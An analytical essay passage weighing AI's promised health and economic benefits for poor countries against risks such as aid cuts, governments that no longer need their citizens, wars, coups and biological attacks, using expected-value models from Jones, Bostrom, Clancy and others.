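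A campaign can succeed in places with much less order, as the one against smallpox did. Refugees returning to Bangladesh after its 1971 war of independence brought the disease back with them, and health workers eliminated it there by 1975. The world's last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, while the country was at war with Ethiopia.

Smallpox was an easier target than polio because one dose of a heat-tolerant vaccine gave good protection. Health workers could also identify infected people by their rash and vaccinate those nearby, without having to reach everyone in the country. Polio, by contrast, spreads mostly through children who look healthy.

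A government would have to do less to deliver the one-dose malaria vaccine that Amodei describes than to deliver polio drops. But even with a vaccine as good as the one for smallpox, malaria would probably be harder to eradicate than smallpox was, because people can carry malaria without symptoms and vaccinators would have to reach each year's newborns for as long as the parasite survived.

### What happened when the aid stopped

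A poor country's health service can also fail because of a decision made abroad. In March 2025 the US government announced it was canceling 83% of the programs of USAID, its foreign aid agency. The drugs, mosquito nets and vaccines still existed, but in many places the money to deliver them stopped.

Researchers predicted in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the cuts to USAID could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They compared 133 countries between 2001 and 2021 to see whether death rates fell further where the agency spent more per person. From this they estimated that USAID had prevented 91 million deaths, and then projected how many people would die without it.

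In The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges 'patently absurd' claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, New York University professor Brown calls the estimate "patently absurd" because it would mean one agency was responsible for more than the entire fall in world mortality over the period. That is a lot to attribute to an agency that typically spent a few dollars per person a year, though it is not impossible, since deaths from HIV might have kept rising without treatment.

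The blog post *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* tested a simpler version of the study's analysis. Higher spending still went with lower mortality, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the blogger grouped the spending differently or used another standard model. The blogger suspected the study's researchers of choosing the methods that gave the strongest results. A commenter replied that the simpler test left out all the original control variables and looked only at deaths from all causes, which could hide a large fall in deaths from malaria or HIV. The commenter is right that the test was weak, so it gives reason to doubt the size of the study's estimate but doesn't refute it.

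The prediction also assumed that the announced cuts would take full effect. The study's coordinator now thinks the real reduction is below 40%, according to Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*. A later study of aid from all donors predicts 9.4 million deaths by 2030 if current trends continue and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*.

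The Center for Global Development (2025), a research group in Washington, separately estimated from the fall in actual spending that 500,000 to 1,000,000 lives were lost in 2025. In Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID*, Lee Crawfurd of the center advises caution about the precise numbers but expects that "people will die in large numbers".

Even the lower end of that range is close to malaria's yearly death toll. If that figure is roughly right, a budget decision in a rich democracy caused nearly as many deaths in one year as a perfect malaria vaccine would prevent. Fatema Sumar of Harvard's Center for International Development says in GBH's *A year after USAID cuts, local groups say impact on humanitarian work* (2026) that no other donor replaced the lost funding. Amodei's estimate that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years depends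 on the same donors, though cheaper treatments would let them do more with less money.

### When a government no longer needs its people

The people who lost treatment could not vote in American elections and paid no American taxes. AI could leave citizens with almost as little influence over their own government.

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil money can neglect its people, because its revenue doesn't depend on their being educated, healthy or content. Drago and Laine expect that once AI can do most work, governments and companies will similarly lose their reason to invest in ordinary people.

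Suppose a government spends $20,000 on a child's health and schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $100,000. With a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $30,000, so the spending more than pays for itself. If AI does most jobs more cheaply, the same spending might raise earnings by only $20,000. The government would then get back $6,000, a net loss of $14,000. It might still spend the money out of decency or to win votes, but it would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

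Most rich countries' governments now depend heavily on taxing people's earnings. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes provide more than 80% of federal revenue. If AI companies earned most of the country's income, the government would have to tax them instead, and would have more reason to listen to those companies.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes a wider process. People influence institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies and governments need their work, just as a usurper needs soldiers. AI could remove this second kind of influence without anyone breaking the law or planning to seize power. For example, a ministry might replace its clerks to save money, and a company might replace its managers because its competitors have done so.

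Kulveit and his colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws help them grow richer. People who get most of their news and conversation from AI may also become less likely to object. Eventually even company heads and politicians might lose control, because anyone who insists on making decisions at human speed will fall behind.

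In 2024 Amodei accepted that AI may in the long run become so good and cheap that most people have nothing to contribute to the economy. He suggested that a large universal basic income might be part of the answer. But a government has to keep choosing to pay a basic income, and people who live on it cannot threaten to strike if it is cut. Amodei expected that people would have to fight for a good outcome, but he didn't say what leverage they would have.

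Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care because retirees vote in large numbers. This is a good reason to doubt that governments look after only the people who are useful to them.

But workers support pensions because they have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, and officials and soldiers obey the elected government that pays them. If nearly everyone depended on the state and AI did the work of officials and soldiers, voters would have fewer ways to make a government respect an election. So votes may protect people well as long as the government still needs someone's cooperation.

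### What oil states show

Norway is the best evidence that a state can become rich without neglecting its people. Companies found a large oil field off its coast in 1969. The state taxes oil profits at 78% and puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Governments are supposed to spend only about 3% of the fund a year, so that later generations benefit too.

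In Equatorial Guinea, oil made income per person one of the highest in Africa, while childhood vaccination rates stayed among the lowest in the world. President Teodoro Obiang had taken power in a coup in 1979, long before the oil money arrived. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy with honest courts and tax collectors when it found oil.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil itself does harm. Michael Ross argued in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil helps autocrats stay in power, partly by letting them keep taxes low and spend freely. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Ross and Jørgen Andersen (2014) replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

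If Ross and Andersen are right, the harm depends on whether rulers control the money. Rulers could control the money from AI by nationalizing the companies or taxing them heavily. Norway also uses heavy taxes to pay into its fund, but its voters and courts can see where the money goes and can punish a government that takes it.

This is encouraging for the countries where most leading AI companies are based, if they keep their elections and courts working well. It is less encouraging for countries that are already autocratic or have no AI companies to tax. Norway, like every other country, has also never faced the harder part of the problem, which is most people's work losing its value. Oil gave its government a second source of money but didn't replace Norwegian workers, who still pay high taxes and can still strike.

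Amodei lists not relying on natural resources among the policies that made East Asia rich. Park Chung-hee needed educated workers partly because South Korea had little oil. AI revenue could tempt a government to rely on it, as oil does.

Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. That would preserve people's influence, but it could slow economic growth. RAND researchers compared a modeled economy in which AI only assists workers with one in which it can replace them completely. On average, the second grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster, which would make it more than 40% larger after ten years. The researchers call this an upper bound because they assumed that fully autonomous AI would be safe and work as intended. If a country gave up even half of that advantage, its companies and generals would press it to catch up with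 its rivals.

### Whether AI can improve government

An optimist could say that AI will fix weak governments before their weakness keeps people from the benefits. Amodei imagines AI making courts fairer and public services easier to access, and watching for violations of people's rights, though he calls these ideas vague and perhaps utopian. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that AI could make governments more competent, and they want governments to start removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI.

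Some early trials support the optimists. In Nigeria's Edo State, the World Bank tested an after-school program in which secondary school students used a chatbot under a teacher's supervision. After six weeks, the students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those outside the program, a large effect for such a short time. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers and the additional hours.

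OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, reported in 2025 on a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Patients did not report clearly better recoveries. Penda had to coach its staff before they paid enough attention to the warnings, and a badly run health ministry might not provide that coaching.

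AI has had mixed results in rich countries' government offices. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant in late 2024, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. When one department studied its staff more closely, it found no evidence that the time saved had made them more productive. Newer AI systems can do whole tasks on their own and may save much more time, but a permit can still take months if three offices have to sign it.

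Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) tested whether AI would judge more impartially than human judges. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a made-up war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the model followed precedent regardless. Amodei hopes for this sort of consistency. It would help people in a country with fair laws, but in a dictatorship an AI judge would apply unjust laws just as consistently, and some defendants would lose the mercy a human judge might have shown.

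The same is true of public services. A government that wants to save money can take an AI that finds every benefit a family is entitled to and use it to find reasons to refuse them. Amodei's proposal would therefore work better if an independent body ran the system on citizens' behalf and the government had to respond to the claims it made. A government that no longer needed its people would have little reason to set up such a body, so the body would have to exist before then.

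Corruption poses a similar difficulty, because the officials who would lose money from an honest system often decide whether to install it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister" and said it would make public contracts free of corruption. Three months later, the head of the state agency that had developed Diella was under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether officials there had rigged contracts.

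## How much of the benefit remains when these risks are counted

The abundance essays describe the benefit if all goes well. A health minister planning the next ten years needs the expected benefit instead, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For example, a ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning $100 is worth $25 on average, so its owner would be unwise to borrow $100 against it.

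### Averaging over good and bad decades

Let *S* be the chance that no breakdown happens during the period, and *r* the retained share, the fraction of the promised benefit that people still receive if one does. The expected fraction of the benefit is

*S* + (1 − *S*)*r*

Suppose a poor country faces a 1% chance each year of a major biological attack, a 2% chance of a great-power war, a 1% chance of a coup and a 3% chance that its government fails. These figures are made up because nobody knows the real ones. The attack or war could happen far away and still cut off the country's supplies.

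If the four risks are independent, the chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 93%. The chance of getting through ten such years, *S*, is about 49%, so the country is slightly more likely than not to suffer at least one of the four dangers, even though each risk is small in any single year. If a breakdown leaves half of the benefit (*r* = 0.5), the expected fraction remaining is about 75%.

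On these figures, the share of health benefits that Amodei guesses could reach the poorest countries would fall from 50% to about 37%. That reduction may be too large, because he presumably allowed for corruption and poor clinics when he chose 50%, in which case including the 3% risk of government failure partly counts them twice.

Real breakdowns tend to happen together. In the extreme case, attacks, wars and coups strike only in years when the government also fails. Each danger is as likely as before, but 97% of years now pass without any of them, so *S* rises to about 74%. Several disasters in one year would probably leave less of the benefit than one would. Even if they left none of it, the expected fraction remaining would be 74%, almost the same as with independent risks. But about a quarter of such countries would then lose all of the benefit, whereas with independent risks about half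 would lose half of it.

Halving the damage from a breakdown reduces the expected loss as much as halving the chance of one, because the expected loss is the chance of a breakdown (1 − *S*) multiplied by the share of the benefit it would destroy (1 − *r*). If the risks are independent, the expected loss is 25%, and either change would cut it to about 13%. Malawi can do little to keep the peace between the United States and China, but it can limit the damage by stockpiling vaccines and continuing to pay its nurses.

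### Late benefits and lost ones

The share of the benefit that remains, *r*, depends on how long the damage lasts. Suppose a malaria vaccine would save 600,000 lives a year from 2036, but a war delays it by five years. By 2041 the war has prevented all of the benefit, so *r* is zero. By 2076 people have had the vaccine for 35 years instead of 40, so *r* is about 88%. The delay is still a permanent loss for the three million people who died during it.

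At the made-up rates above, the country has only a 3% chance of going 50 years without a breakdown, so the long-run benefit depends almost entirely on what its people could save or rebuild. Most wars and epidemics end within a decade, and researchers can then go back to work. But a dictator who controlled superintelligence might never have to leave, so a 1% chance of a coup could do more harm in the long run than a 2% chance of a war.

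### How one breakdown leads to another

War tends to lead to emergency rule. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament kept postponing the vote during the Second World War. When the election was held in 1945, Winston Churchill lost and gave up power. A government that had built AI surveillance to catch enemy agents might give up power less readily.

Weak states are slow to notice outbreaks. Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, but health officials did not identify it until March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, most of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

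An attack can also start a war, even with a country that had no part in it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, some American politicians and commentators suspected Iraq. The FBI took until 2008 to name an American army scientist as the culprit. If an engineered disease killed a million people, voters would want someone to blame within days, and blaming the wrong country could be disastrous.

Such a chain reaction lowers *r* but does not change *S*, because something has already gone wrong when it begins. If a war leaves 70% of the benefit and a coup during the war takes half of what is left, people keep 35%. Governments that cannot prevent the first breakdown may still prevent the second, for example by passing a law now that limits how long emergency powers last.

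### Whether wealth makes the world safer

Growth might also make breakdowns less likely. In *Life and Growth* (2016), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers a society in which research is a game of Russian roulette. It usually makes people richer, but there is a small chance that it kills them. Research is worth the risk if, approximately,

*g* > *v* × *π*/(1 − *π*)

where *g* is the growth that successful research brings, *π* is the chance of disaster, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans. Their choices imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 to them, and they consume about $40,000 a year. On that figure, growth of 2% justifies a risk of up to 0.33%.

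The acceptable risk falls as people get richer, and how fast it falls depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Economists measure this with risk aversion, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, while if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In the second case, *v* rises from 6 to 13 when Americans become twice as rich, and growth of 2% then justifies a risk of only 0.15%.

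Jones's 2010 draft gives the example of someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. Sushi for breakfast would add little, but another day of life would add a lot.

In a fuller version of the model, scientists can work on products that people enjoy or on products that keep them alive. Jones finds that a rich society should keep moving scientists to life-saving products if *γ* is above about 1.3. American research seems to have moved in this direction. Health's share of the country's research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, according to Jones's 2013 version. Drugs and medical equipment made up about 4% of American patents in 1963 and more than 13% in 1999.

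The evidence on how people value their lives is less clear. Two studies that Jones cites found that the value of a life rises about twice as fast as income, while a review of many studies found that it rises more slowly than income. Jones also warns that health spending is a poor measure of safety, because it includes cosmetic surgery.

Safety from war and plague is harder to buy than health care. The usual American figure values a life at about $10 million, so removing a 0.1% chance of death is worth $10,000 to each person and more than $3 trillion to the country. But nobody can buy a treaty or a clean-air standard alone, and everyone wants others to pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which reviews models of this kind, notes that rising wealth may not reduce the risk if people cannot coordinate. Some spending on safety, such as buying missiles, can make war more likely.

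Wealth might still help keep the peace. Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, argued that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states make military conflict less likely. He also argued that these factors explain why democracies rarely fight each other, which most scholars had credited to democracy itself. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tests the second claim and finds that most of his economic measures are too weakly related to democracy or peace to explain the pattern.

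Both wealth and democracy may help keep the peace. But if free markets also help, a country that made everything it needed with AI and robots might trade less with its rivals and have less to lose by fighting them. The two-period example of a declining country also showed that the promise of future wealth can lead to war.

### Whether the wealth comes in time

During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy thought the risk of nuclear war was between a third and a half. Jones argued in the 2010 draft that if the war had killed a large part of humanity, the previous 30 years of innovation would seem to have done more harm than good. The United States was already one of the richest countries in the world, but its wealth had not protected it from this risk.

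*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that slowing growth isn't safe either if dangerous technology already exists. Faster growth can bring protective technology sooner and make people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Suppose a world faces a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until it develops good defenses. If developing them takes 30 years, the total risk is about 26%. If AI shortens that to 10 years, the total risk falls to about 10%. But if the faster pace also triples the yearly risk, the total is again about 26%.

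The argument therefore depends on whether speed itself is dangerous. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration typically raises the risk only if policy fails in an extreme way or acceleration directly adds to the danger. Amodei thinks acceleration might add to it, since he expects the pace he predicts to be close to the limit of what society can absorb without turbulence. Fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead can also start a war that slower progress would have avoided.

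The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he is unconvinced by the argument that rising wealth will eventually reduce the danger. If he is right, hurrying would bring the benefits sooner but would not lead to a time when people are safe.

### How much danger the benefits justify

Jones applies the same reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year brings 10% growth and a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. The society should stop once *v* reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10.

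If *γ* is 1, *v* rises so slowly that the society should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *v* is already too high at the start, and Americans should not run the AI at all.

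Poorer people could reasonably disagree. If *γ* is 1, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a *v* of about 3.7. That person should want to run the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%, because extra consumption matters more to people who have little. The countries that would decide are mostly rich, and their citizens may be more cautious than people in poorer countries such as Malawi would like.

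In a second model, society faces the danger only once, when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the largest risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
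| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people can enjoy only so much in a day. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life.

Most of the case for accepting danger depends on the cures, and a breakdown could prevent them. If AI brings 10% growth but has only a 50% chance of halving the death rate, perhaps because a war might interrupt the research, the acceptable risk with *γ* at 2 falls from 29% to about 19%. If the cures never come, it falls to 4.9%.

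Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, so the same limits apply to wars and epidemics. A 4.9% risk corresponds to about 400 million expected deaths, far more than the COVID-19 pandemic caused. Jones adds that many people would think a risk of extinction worse than the same number of expected deaths without extinction, which would justify more caution.

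Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reaches a similar conclusion about speeding up science in general. In his model, the benefits to health and income outweigh the dangers if new technology kills fewer than about 0.15% of people each year and cannot end civilization. That threshold is roughly 12 million deaths a year, about a thousand times as many as GovAI's scenario for AI-assisted attacks would add.

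The answer changes once Clancy includes the chance that an engineered disease ends civilization. He uses estimates from a tournament in which experts and forecasters with good records debated such risks. The experts' estimates imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the forecasters' estimates. In one version of the model, the experts' estimates make faster science a mistake if the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present well-being. Clancy leans toward the forecasters, whose estimates would usually favor going faster. The decision therefore depends on very small probabilities that nobody can measure.

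### The same world without AI

A world without advanced AI has wars and epidemics too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to weigh the danger of an operation against the danger of going without it.

He estimates that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone. It still raises life expectancy if

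(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation counts only people alive now, and Bostrom stresses in the paper's introduction that a full answer would have to include other important factors. It also assumes that very little kills people once they stop aging. A life expectancy of 1,400 years requires a yearly death rate of about 0.07%. A 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, such as a war or plague, that killed a tenth of humanity would add 0.1 percentage points to that rate and cut life expectancy to about 590 years. Launching would still be worthwhile at any *x* below about 93%, but people would lose more than half of the promised years, and they would lose even more if medicine could keep them alive longer.

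Bostrom expects superintelligence to help prevent such catastrophes, which would restore some of those years. He also finds that it can be worth waiting while safety research makes progress, though usually for less than ten years. Governments could use that time to prepare for attacks and coups.

Only the danger that AI adds should count against it. Suppose that without AI the yearly risks in the first example were 0.3% for an attack, 1.5% for a war, 0.7% for a coup and an unchanged 3% for government failure. The country would have about a 57% chance of a safe decade, compared with 49% with AI. AI would therefore have raised the risk of a breakdown by 8 percentage points, to 51%.

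Suppose everything people have now is worth 100, and a breakdown would destroy half of it and half of what AI adds. Without AI, people can expect to keep about 79. With AI, they can expect to keep 75% of a larger total, so they are better off if AI adds more than about 5. If AI instead brought a 3% yearly chance of losing everything permanently, on top of the risks people already faced, it would have to add more than about 36 to leave them better off.

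The cures and growth that Amodei forecasts are probably worth more than 36 to people in a poor country, so AI can be worth having even if a breakdown is likely. But a large chance of permanent loss would reverse that conclusion, and the calculation leaves out everyone born after the first ten years.

The best evidence on how much danger AI adds is about biology. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. They would raise that to 1.3% if half of the beginners in a future laboratory trial succeeded with AI, so very capable models would add about one percentage point a year.

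Diseases that nobody engineered are also a large part of the danger. In the tournament that Clancy used, the forecasters estimated a 4% chance that an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and a 3.6% chance that another kind of disease would. The experts estimated about 10% and 8%. AI could reduce the danger from both kinds by speeding up vaccine development.

There are no comparable figures for war or coups, and AI could raise or lower the risk of either. Most government failure has nothing to do with AI, because many governments were weak long before it existed. That weakness is a good reason to expect less from AI than has been promised, but hardly to reject it.

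### What each breakdown would do to each promise

A single value of *r* hides large differences between the promises. A coup, for example, might leave laboratories running but prevent a stronger democracy. The table covers four breakdowns separately: an attack about as deadly as COVID-19, a long war without nuclear weapons, a lasting seizure of power in a country that leads in AI, and a poor country whose government cannot or will not serve its people. A benefit is "kept" if most people still get it roughly on time, "delayed" if it comes years late, and "lost" if it does not come until somebody reverses the breakdown.

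Some of these judgments are close. A usurper might keep the cures for loyal citizens, so that everyone else would lose them. A nuclear war would turn most of the delayed benefits into lost ones. Foreign companies can sell cheap intelligence over the internet to people in a badly governed country, but only to those who have electricity and a connection.

| Promise | Biological attack | Great-power war | Seizure of power | Government failure |
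|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures | Delayed: hospitals suspend trials, and governments restrict work with viruses | Delayed: armies take chips and money from research | Kept: the ruler wants cures too, and sharing them may cost little | Delayed: other countries find the cures, but local clinics cannot deliver them reliably |
| Growth in poor countries | Delayed: trade and travel shrink, then recover | Delayed: exports, aid and imported technology dry up | Kept: poor countries can still buy technology, though aid may fall | Lost: officials waste good advice, and investors stay away |
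| Cheap intelligence | Kept: data centers keep running, with tighter limits on biology | Delayed: a war over Taiwan stops most supplies of advanced chips | Lost: the ruler keeps the strongest AI from possible opponents | Kept: foreign companies can still sell it |
| Stronger democracy | Delayed: emergency controls may outlast the epidemic | Delayed: leaders postpone elections and expand surveillance | Lost: the ruler will not allow a fair vote | Lost: officials ignore citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need |
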